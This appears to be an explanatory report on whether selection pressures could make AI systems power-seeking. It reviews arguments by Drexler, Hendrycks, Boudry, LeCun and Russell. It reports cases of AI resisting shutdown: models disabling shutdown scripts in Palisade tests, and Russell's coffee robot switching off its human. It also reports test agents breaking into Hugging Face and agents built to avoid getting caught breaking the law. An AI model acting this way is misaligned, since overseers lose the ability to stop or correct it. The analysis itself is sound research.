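# Whether AI systems face the kind of selection that made organisms and institutions powerful

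## Simple rules, power and selection: the argument and its terms

Organisms, firms and states often gain ground by following simple rules, without an overall plan. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight while the food around it grows richer and otherwise tumbles off in a random direction. The species has settled in the guts of warm-blooded animals worldwide using rules about that simple. A chain of shops can grow for decades by matching its rivals' prices and opening branches near its profitable ones. Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence take such cases as a precedent. Today's AI models learn many rules of thumb in training, possibly with no single goal behind them. If loose collections of rules made bacteria and companies powerful, they might do the same for an AI model. Others object that the precedent depends on natural selection, or something like it, and that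 AI systems face no such process.

Here, a *heuristic* is a rule of behaviour that a system follows when particular situations trigger it, without working out the long-run consequences. A *heuristic bundle* is many heuristics acting together in one system, with no single goal behind them. *Power* means the ability to secure resources, influence or continued operation across many situations.

The comparison has some appeal as a description. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, held that "a loose hierarchical bundle of evolved/learned heuristics" is the natural state of an organism or agent, and that the perfectly rational planner of economics textbooks is a drastic idealisation. Biology also has many cases of behaviour that looks strategic even though nobody planned it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the lancet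 liver fluke, a parasite that, without intending to, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

### The objection and its premises

The objection starts from how the fluke came by its habits. Its ancestors lived among a great many worms whose habits worked less well, and those worms left few descendants or none. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

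1. Heuristic bundles yield power mainly because selection removes the bundles that fail.
2. Nothing comparable removes failing AI systems once their developers have deployed them, that is, put them to use.
3. So the success of organisms, firms and states is no precedent for AI systems.

The conclusion removes only one reason to expect an AI system made of heuristics to be powerful, and it doesn't rule out others. The argument also depends heavily on two imprecise words, "mainly" in the first premise and "comparable" in the second.

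Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, comes closest to holding the argument as a whole. He says developers select parameters, architectures, training methods and datasets for how well they serve a task, not for the system's own persistence. This is premise 2 with the emphasis on "comparable", since AI systems do undergo selection, but of a different kind. Drexler is mainly concerned with whether AI systems acquire a drive to survive, rather than whether they acquire power, so his essay supports the second premise more directly than the first.

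Hendrycks denies premise 2. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries already decides which AI systems spread and which disappear, and that it will favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI development satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection, but liken it to domestication, in which people decide which animals breed and for what traits. So they accept premise 2 as long as people keep control. If AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, the premise fails, and they agree with Hendrycks that the result could be gravely dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar line between *breeder scenarios*, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They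 think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Boudry, replying in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), treats this distinction as much the same as the one between domesticated and feral AI, and emphasises who controls reproduction.

Another way to deny premise 2 is to argue that selection happens inside the model during training. Training strengthens some patterns of behaviour and weakens others according to their results, so it may have finished removing failures before the model is deployed.

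One challenge to Premise 1 is instrumental convergence, the argument that resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with goals may seek them whether or not selection shaped it. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as a separate line of reasoning. If the argument is right, the objection could be sound about bacteria and still give little reassurance about AI. Premise 1 is also open to doubt in the case of firms, since Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, credits their complex features mainly to human intelligence and only slightly to selection.

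### What selection requires

*Selection*, in the broad sense, occurs when a trait becomes more or less common or influential because it affects which of its bearers persist or are copied. The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in their contribution to later generations (heredity). A population will evolve if all three hold.

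The principles require little. Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural as well as genetic. Selection also doesn't depend on scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The principles apply even to things that aren't alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with a copying enzyme, evolved. In the presence of a chemical that hampers copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

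Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, revised the third principle to require that the trait be heritable, rather than fitness itself. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable. Height will then increase in the next generation even if tall and short individuals do equally well from that point on. Lewontin's own later wording has this form. Parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. Godfrey-Smith also saw no reason to require that variation be random, or to exclude a breeder's choices from natural selection. Much of AI development readily meets these standards, which is why Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions, and why Boudry and Friederich answer that a process can meet them marginally, without meeting them as fully as living things do.

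Yudkowsky set seven conditions, which demand much more, because he was asking a different question, namely how much selection it takes to build complicated machinery. Entities must replicate, and they must vary substantially both in their traits and in how much they reproduce. The traits and the reproduction must stay correlated. Inheritance must be faithful over many generations. Births must be frequent enough that newcomers form a significant part of the breeding population. All this must continue through many iterations.

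Faithful inheritance is the most important condition in the argument. By Yudkowsky's figures, DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore last the 768 generations it needs to spread, and a second gene that depends on it can then begin to spread. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection more than four generations back are lost. Companies have this problem because much of a company's character comes from the people at the top, and a chief executive cannot be copied when the company spins off a subsidiary.

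Yudkowsky uses stars as a contrast case. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be seen, so the stars we see are disproportionately long-lived. But a star that happens to burn for longer does not pass this trait on to other stars, and nobody expects astronomers to find intricate structures inside stars that seem designed to keep them burning. This is *one-off filtering*, which removes failures from an existing set without copying the survivors' traits into a new generation. *Cumulative selection* repeats over many generations with faithful copying, so that small improvements add up. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case to the stars, which he calls "culling", where disease kills one type in a population faster than another and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, but he is inclined to call this a part of evolution by natural selection that is insufficient on its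 own.

Even severe selection may build nothing, but it can still do harm, as a reader commented under Yudkowsky's post. For example, if tiny self-copying robots each have a circuit that stops the copying at some point, and one robot's offspring lack a working circuit, one step of selection is enough for that robot's descendants to overrun the rest. This limits what Yudkowsky's list can prove about AI. All seven conditions matter if selection would have to assemble, piece by piece, the rules that give an AI system power. But if training or human design has already given some systems such rules, a round or two of copying could make those rules common.

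### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a formula that keeps the effect of selection apart from the effect of imperfect copying. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, with slightly simplified notation, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in one parent. For a rule that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 for agents that have it and 0 for the rest. The average of z over all parents is z̄, which for such a rule is the share of agents that have it, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from the parents to their offspring. A parent's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number that parents leave, so w averages 1. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when agents with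 the rule leave more copies than agents without it. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between a parent's offspring and the parent, and E means the average over all parents. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

In a population of 100 agents, 20 carry a rule for gathering resources. Carriers leave 1.2 copies each on average and the others leave 1.0. The next generation has 24 carriers and 80 others, 104 in all, so the carriers' share rises from 20% to about 23.1%. In the equation, the average number of copies is 1.04, so w for a carrier is 1.2 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.154. Since z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the others, the average of w times z is 0.2 × 1.154, or about 0.231. Subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.2, leaves a covariance of about 0.031, which is the rise of 3.1 percentage points. The second term is zero because copying was perfect.

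If half of the carriers' copies lose the rule, the first term stays at 0.031, but Δz becomes −0.5 for carriers, and the second term is 0.2 × 1.154 × (−0.5), or about −0.115. The rule's share falls to about 11.5%, although the rule is as useful as before. With these numbers, losing the rule in about 13% of carriers' copies would cancel its advantage.

The gap between perfect and faulty copying widens over generations. If copying is perfect and the advantage holds, carriers make up just over 90% of the population after twenty generations. If half the copies lose the rule in each generation, carriers make up less than 7% after two generations.

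Because w is relative, a trait does not become more common through benefits that everyone shares. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene saves its whole species from extinction but becomes no more common within it. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, add that a positive covariance does not show that the trait caused the success, since something else may have caused both. For example, an AI model with a resource-gathering rule might spread because its developer has more money and more customers, rather than because of the rule.

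### How a language model is trained, released and replaced

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models or agents built on them. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights or parameters. These values start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Developers then run the network over enormous amounts of text and have it predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The model's rules form because they help it predict, without anyone writing them.

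A second stage turns the predictor into something people can use. This stage uses reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model questions and tasks, score what it does, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They test the result, sometimes train it further, and decide whether to release it. When they release it, they normally freeze the weights and load identical copies onto many computers, where each copy serves users without learning anything permanent from them.

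Developers usually replace a model soon after releasing it. They may train the old weights further (fine-tuning), train a new model to imitate the old one's outputs (distillation), or start again from random weights with much of the same data, code and know-how. Customers move to the new version, and the developer eventually withdraws the old one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, which makes 25 to 120 cycles in a human generation.

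### Four things that selection can act on

Lewontin's principles apply to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations, so anyone making an argument about selection has to specify which of them they mean. In AI, selection could act on at least four things: the patterns inside a model, model versions, running copies, and the organisations that use them.

*Patterns inside a model* gain or lose strength during training. This report calls this *behavioural selection* when the results of the model's behaviour determine which patterns grow. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies useful patterns among the initially random weights. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, disagrees and classes the training of a single model as "developmental optimisation",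 closer to the growth of one animal than to the evolution of a species. But growth can involve selection too, so the biology does not settle the matter. Lewontin cites the theory that the body holds many types of immune cell, each making its own antibody, and an infection causes the matching type to multiply.

Dalla Riva proposes studying *model versions*. In his scheme, a trained model is the organism, fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training are reproduction, and changes of architecture or data are mutation. *Commercial filtering*, meaning the effect of release decisions, customer choice and withdrawal, determines which versions stay in use and which traits their successors have. Versions do inherit from earlier ones, but the lines of descent are not always clear. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as an heir if it reuses an earlier model's architecture and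 data, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats models made by averaging the weights of others as the offspring of several parents. The pace is slow by Yudkowsky's measure, since 768 generations at three months to a year each would take roughly 190 to 770 years. With the 20% advantage in the worked case, however, the versions that have it would grow from a fifth of the population to nine tenths in only 5 to 20 years. Hendrycks expects AI systems that design their own successors to go through several generations in minutes.

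Lo and Zhao define the individual as a *running copy*, or more exactly as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Copies that share an inherited policy form a lineage, and a copy's offspring are the copies that its earnings and its human supporters keep running in the next cycle. Selection cannot act among identical copies because they have no inherited differences, so any change has to come from one lineage taking computing power from another. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the pure case, in which two lineages never alter their behaviour and the population adapts only because their shares shift. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will at least at first decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

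*Organisations* compete as well. A company or an army that adopts an effective AI system may displace one that does not, and the system's traits then spread with its user's success. The system is more like a piece of equipment than a competitor, and whether it spreads can depend on factors unrelated to its rules, such as its owner's credit.

Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin's example is a mutant form of the mould *Aspergillus*, in which an abnormal hereditary particle crowds out the normal kind inside the cell, but any mould left with only the abnormal kind dies. Okasha and Otsuka give a version of the Price equation for such cases, in which the covariance between groups and the covariance within them can have opposite signs. In AI, training could steadily strengthen a habit of telling graders what they want to hear, and testers who noticed the habit could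 then block the finished version's release. The distinction between levels also matters for premise 2. Drexler's claim that nothing selects AI systems for their own persistence is about whole systems, and it could be true of them even if training selects strongly among the patterns inside them.

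## The case that AI systems lack the selection that shaped organisms

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave an early version of the objection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, that helps an animal pursue its goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection supplied those goals by giving animals instincts to survive and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

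LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, although the males of both species fight over mates. These cases suggest that natural selection can produce intelligence without much desire for dominance. But the article's argument depends on a different claim, that only natural selection can produce a drive to survive or dominate, and these examples can't establish that.

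### What machine learning selects

Drexler makes a more careful case. His 2019 report on superintelligence, quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services*, already treated agents as one class of product that AI can supply, not as a requirement for progress. *The Resource Frame* starts from the principle that whatever does the selecting determines what survives, and so what exists.

In biology, selection acts on whole organisms. Every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of DNA copying that goes back billions of years. An animal that couldn't survive long enough to breed passed nothing on, whatever its other abilities. Self-preservation therefore took priority over other abilities, and Drexler holds that every mental capacity in animals exists because it supported behaviour that helped them survive and reproduce.

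Machine learning selects for performance at every level. Training keeps the parameter settings that reduce error, and researchers keep the architectures (network layouts) that learn efficiently and the training procedures and datasets that reliably produce useful behaviour. None of this selection depends on how long a particular system lasts. If two chatbots answer equally well but one would resist deletion if it could, they get the same score, so training does not favour the one that resists.

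Drexler next argues that a failed organism affects later generations only through its absence, while gradient descent uses the errors of a failed neural network state to produce a slightly better one. Useful designs also spread between projects through publications and shared code, whereas bats could not copy the wings that birds had evolved.

This difference is real, but it supports the objection less than it seems to. Evolution relies on removing failures because it has hardly any other way to improve organisms, whereas training has another, less wasteful way to improve AI systems. If an AI system can acquire good heuristics without a long line of failed predecessors, the lack of one is a poor reason to expect its heuristics to be bad.

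Finally, Drexler doubts that an AI system has a lasting self to preserve. Developers increasingly build compound systems, in which dozens of models may start up on demand, do a brief task and stop. Many copies of a deployed system can also share updates drawn from their combined experience, so knowledge and skill persist without a lasting individual. An organism has to reproduce, exist continuously and act in the world, but each of these is optional for an AI system. More complex tasks will make lasting memory valuable, but Drexler thinks a self with a drive to preserve itself wouldn't be useful for doing them.

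That argument works well against the comparison with animals but less well against the one with firms and states. A firm is also made of replaceable parts, and it can keep its market for a century while its entire staff turns over. Drexler likens compound systems to organisations, with separate units for planning, decision, execution and monitoring, to show that people could keep the decisions for themselves. But the likeness also means that a system can become powerful without a unified self.

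### No stake in being copied

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, applies similar reasoning to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings does not know it is fooling anyone. The deception still serves its genes, in the limited sense that moths that fool predators leave more copies of them. Boudry finds no such loop in a deployed language model, because how well it deceives people has no effect on its future copying. Replying to his published commentary on their work, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had argued that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over people. He answers that training produces only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot that professes undying love only appears to love.

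The claim is sound for a single version between its release and its withdrawal, because the model's file stays the same whether it misleads a user successfully or gets caught. The claim is weaker across versions, because developers can train the next model on records of what users liked, which may pass on a habit of telling users pleasing falsehoods. The claim also has little bearing on power, since a system that tricks someone out of money has the money whether or not it had any interest in getting it. Boudry (2026) comes close to granting this in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, where he says that role-play with the same effects as deception is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

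Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches Boudry's conclusion from a theory of life. Organisms must constantly rebuild themselves, and natural selection eliminated those that failed. Over time, the surviving lineages also evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls *vicarious selectors*. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no body to maintain in this way. If the electricity fails, it stops, and data centre staff do the repairs. Heylighen concludes that nothing in the selective pressures on AI, or in its learning algorithms, would produce a desire for power.

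Yet Heylighen also counts reinforcement learning as a form of selection, so on his account selection does remove an AI system's failing heuristics. He says the test is usefulness to people rather than survival. This form of the objection therefore depends on whether selection for usefulness can also produce power.

Heylighen also disputes the usual case for power-seeking machines, in which a system calculates the best route to a goal. He argues that no physical computer could carry out that calculation in a realistic world. But he says that organisms never perform it either. They run on many local selectors that are never combined into a single score, and organisms of that kind did become powerful. The impossibility of perfect calculation therefore wouldn't stop an AI system that runs on a bundle of heuristics from becoming powerful.

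### What the survivors can tell us

All these versions rest on the fact that the bacteria, companies and states people cite as precedents are the ones that lasted. People rarely cite a shop that copied its rivals' prices and closed within a year. If most of the failures have been forgotten, the survivors are weak evidence of how a typical bundle of heuristics fares.

Suppose that 1 bundle in 1,000 gains power and the others vanish without a trace. Out of a million bundles, 1,000 become powerful, and a historian who looks afterwards finds only those 1,000. If half of all bundles had gained power, the historian would find 500,000. Every known bundle is powerful in both cases, so the historian can't use that fact to tell a success rate of 0.1% from one of 50% without knowing how many bundles there were at the start.

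In practice some failures leave records. If the historian finds every powerful bundle and 1 in 100 of the others, the records contain 1,000 powerful bundles and 9,990 powerless ones. About 9.1% of the recorded bundles are powerful, which is 91 times the true rate. In general, if powerful bundles are k times as likely as others to leave a record, the odds that a recorded bundle is powerful are k times the true odds. In this example, k is 100.

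The argument works well against anyone who infers that heuristic bundles usually become powerful from the fact that the familiar ones did. It does not work against the weaker claim that such bundles *can* become powerful without an overall plan, since one survivor proves that claim. A low success rate also does not guarantee that powerful bundles are rare in total. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 3% in 30 independent attempts and about 63% in 1,000. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on what counts as an independent attempt. A million copies of one model share the same heuristics, so they amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts.

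A more serious limit is that a trained AI model isn't a typical unselected bundle. An untrained network is the closest thing to one. Developers release systems that have passed a severe filter for doing tasks well, and bundles capable of gaining power may be far more common among those systems than among unselected bundles.

The same million bundles can illustrate this. Suppose 10,000 of them, or 1%, pass training and testing, and these include 800 of the 1,000 bundles that can gain power, because those 800 are good enough at tasks. Then 8% of the released systems can gain power, which is 80 times the original rate of 0.1%, although nobody selected for power or persistence. If ability at tasks were unrelated to power, only 1% of the bundles that can gain power would pass, and the rate would stay at 0.1%.

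These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the survivorship argument is reassuring about AI only if doing tasks well and gaining power are largely unrelated abilities. That seems unlikely, because planning, persuasion and programming help with both. Drexler allows for the same effect in biology, where a feature may exist because it directly helped its bearers reproduce or as a by-product of something else that did.

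### The coffee robot

LeCun and Zador faced a version of this problem as soon as their article appeared. LeCun linked to it on Facebook, and several well-known AI researchers joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. A commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would have reason to resist shutdown, because it could not make money once shut down. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, then expressed the point mathematically.

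Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the errand takes ten steps, with a 1% chance at each step that the human switches the robot off. If the robot leaves the human alone, it delivers the coffee 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of the time. If it presses the button first, with no penalty for doing so, it always delivers. The best policy is therefore to press the button, even though the robot has no hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

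Zador objected that killing people in the real world is risky, since others would retaliate or build robots to guard against it. With the numbers above, if the robot faced a 20% risk of being stopped by retaliation after pressing the button, it would deliver only 80% of the time and would do better to leave the human alone. He thought killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy, and said an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead. Russell replied that his claim was about the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

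Zador was right that whether the machine gains by pressing the button depends on what it loses by doing so. But his reply changed only those losses, and the question for the article was whether a machine that had never evolved could have a reason to keep itself running. Russell was right that it could, since the machine in his model has such a reason.

LeCun's answers were mostly about engineering and had little to do with evolution. He said that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that goals that only serve another goal are much weaker than built-in ones. He also said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. They could add new terms to its objective when problems appeared, attack it physically, or build a second machine to stop it. Russell pointed out that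 Facebook itself had set its platform to maximise clicks and later dropped that objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun took this as proof that people notice and correct such mistakes.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher in the thread, suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not. By then the dispute was no longer about natural selection. LeCun and Zador had argued in their article that machines would have no drive to survive because they hadn't evolved, but now they were arguing that competent people would keep any such drive in check. That may be correct, but it is a separate argument that depends on how carefully companies work.

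LeCun later gave the objection more useful support when he observed that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained them all in advance to meet an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. This fairly describes a heuristic bundle, and it distinguishes such systems from Russell's robot, which works out the best policy for its goal. But a system can still benefit from a rule it follows without regard to any objective. If training has left a model with a habit of removing whatever interrupts its work, the model will act on that habit without calculating whether doing so helps it fetch the coffee.

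### Power as a by-product

In a note to *The Resource Frame*, Drexler grants that AI systems can show goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour. He says this can come from reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with an environment, imitation of human behaviour in the training data, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and the pursuit of profit. He calls the result "contingent agency", because it depends on conditions and choices, and contrasts it with the foundational drives of organisms. He says that training a system to win a game does not in itself train it to want to play. The first version of the essay, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), allowed that some selective pressures might produce foundational drives in AI. In the revised sentence, he grants only that some "deployment patterns" might lead to such behaviour.

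This concession lets Drexler accept that AI systems can act to preserve themselves, as long as people can prevent it by changing the training, the design or the rules. The narrower claim still matters, because a habit that comes from one kind of training is probably easier to remove than a drive that underlies all of a system's other behaviour. But imitation of human writing and reinforcement learning are standard parts of training, so self-preserving behaviour that depends on them can be normal too.

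Experiments support the idea that resistance to shutdown is a by-product of training. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit one. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time in a later round with stronger instructions. Palisade suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding might have rewarded models for getting round obstacles.

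No one had selected these models for staying switched on, so the results suggest that self-preserving behaviour can appear without selection for persistence. They also give Drexler some support, because the behaviour varied widely between developers and one sentence of instruction removed most of it in o3. Chin stresses that researchers designed such tests to provoke rare behaviour, and that none of the tests shows a survival drive like an animal's.

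A less artificial case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay called this functional self-preservation and replication. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. On that account, the agents broke in because they were trying to do well on the test, not because they had a drive to survive.

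Boudry's answer to Russell is that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, although it can't win if someone unplugs it. The example proves little, because a chess program has no move that affects its plug. Chin expects self-preserving behaviour only where a system has a goal, some awareness of its situation and tools with which to act. In an exchange with a reader in the Human Progress newsletter, Boudry offers a better case, an intelligent drone with orders to find its target and blow itself up. The drone has no general wish to survive, but dodging fire helps it reach the target, and until then it may be as hard to stop as an animal defending its life.

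The same disagreement appears in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it must survive to reach the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system cares about surviving only if it has something like a body, which it must keep working or lose. Di Paolo may well be right about what caring requires, but an agent that disables a shutdown script stays on whether or not it cares. Mitchell also warns that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage while merely playing a role.

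Drexler also claims that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. He says they must show that every sufficiently capable AI system becomes dangerously autonomous, while he need only show that some designs avoid it. That would prove that safe designs are possible, but not that companies will choose them. His opponents' case also doesn't require every system to become dangerous, only a few widely used ones.

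The lack of selection for persistence probably affects how long an AI system keeps seeking power. An organism always needs to stay alive, but LeCun's robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee. A system that seeks power only as a by-product of a task should stop seeking it when the task is done. That is reassuring for errands, but much less so for Olds's stock-market trader, whose task never ends.

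## The case that competition breeds self-serving AI, and the reply that people breed tame AI

Drexler, LeCun and Zador hold that nothing selects AI systems for looking after themselves. Hendrycks thinks competition does. Companies and armies choose AI systems in order to beat their rivals, and he expects the systems that succeed to be good at spreading themselves, whatever their makers intended.

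He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would hold it back, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Because the claim is about the most influential agents rather than the average one, careful developers can't refute it by building some harmless systems. If he is right, less careful developers will build systems that outcompete the harmless ones.

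### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks easily shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary because individuals, companies and armies will adapt general models to their own needs. New versions will resemble earlier ones because developers customise, copy and imitate what already works. Some versions will spread faster because they are more accurate or efficient. He compares AI with web browsers. Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible with many websites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft retired it in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

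The example also shows that meeting the conditions for selection implies little by itself, since decades of such selection led no browser to seek power. Hendrycks answers that Darwinian selection becomes worrying when it acts on agents, which behave flexibly and can change the world directly. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and one so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second tends to last. A system could also win users by only seeming useful, since people who try to reward true answers actually reward answers they believe are true.

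None of this requires bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother readier to mate, but they need not understand why they do it. These killings cause an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks likewise defines selfishness by its effects, calling behaviour selfish if it helps the agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. By this definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also calls AI systems selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because people then have less control over what happens inside them.

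Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Under it, a power loom that sold well and put weavers out of work would also be selfish. Hendrycks then says that selfish agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", but his definition doesn't support this claim about motives. The definition does suit the question of power, because a system that holds on to resources and influence has power whatever its motives.

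Natural selection also produces altruism, mainly towards relatives, who share an animal's genes, and towards partners who return favours. Hendrycks argues that these conditions are unlikely to hold between people and AI systems that surpass them in every respect.

### Selection among the users of AI

Hendrycks also describes how power could pass to AI systems through the organisations that use them. At first, people check an AI system's work. When months or years pass without a correction, the checks seem wasteful and managers drop them. A company that used to give its AI detailed descriptions of each advertisement starts asking it for a whole campaign. Later it gives the AI a bank account, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Each step makes the company more efficient, so companies and countries that hold back fall behind those that don't.

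Suppose companies that delegate heavily to AI start with a tenth of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The delegators will have half the market after about sixteen and a half years, even if no company changes its policy. If the slower companies imitate the faster ones, heavy delegation becomes the norm sooner. This can happen without any AI system copying itself or any developer wanting a selfish one.

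This kind of selection favours some forms of selfishness and works against others. An AI system that steals from its own company weakens it, but one that cheats outsiders on the company's behalf may strengthen it. Hendrycks compares agents under the rule "don't break the law" with agents under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second group can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so is profitable and safe. Competition between companies could therefore produce AI systems that are loyal to their owners and ruthless towards everyone else. These systems would still gain power, because their owners would keep handing them more decisions.

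Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it performed better but was harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't expected. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history supports the claim that developers give up transparency for performance. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting systems have become more selfish, even in Hendrycks's wide sense.

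### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion, a probability of doom above 80%, from verbal argument alone. Cowen wanted a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, that included two additional points. First, people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, just as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Second, few people look for ruthless employees, so it isn't obvious that they would look for ruthless AI.

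People could also control AI systems with the kind of contract economists study for owners who can't watch everything a worker does. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the owner can take a fixed fee and let the worker keep the rest of the earnings, so the worker gets the full benefit of doing the job well. Marginal Revolution suggests that such contracts might work perfectly with AI systems indifferent to risk and tolerably with cautious ones. If the systems did no work, people would stop investing in them. But such a contract assumes that the AI system wants the payment and that people can enforce the terms. It also doesn't protect outsiders whom the system might harm while earning its money.

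Even a crude model shows why Cowen's request was reasonable. Suppose a scrupulous AI agent earns 100 in each cycle, and an unscrupulous one earns 105 by sometimes breaking the law. Getting caught costs 60. If the chance of getting caught is q per cycle, the unscrupulous agent earns 105 − 60q on average, which beats 100 only if q is below about 8.3%. It earns 99 if q is 10% and 102 if q is 5%. If the number of copies grows in proportion to earnings, the 2% advantage in the second case takes the unscrupulous type from 1% of the population to half in about 232 cycles. Lo and Zhao give a range of three months to a year per cycle for training and deployment, so this would take between 58 and 232 years.

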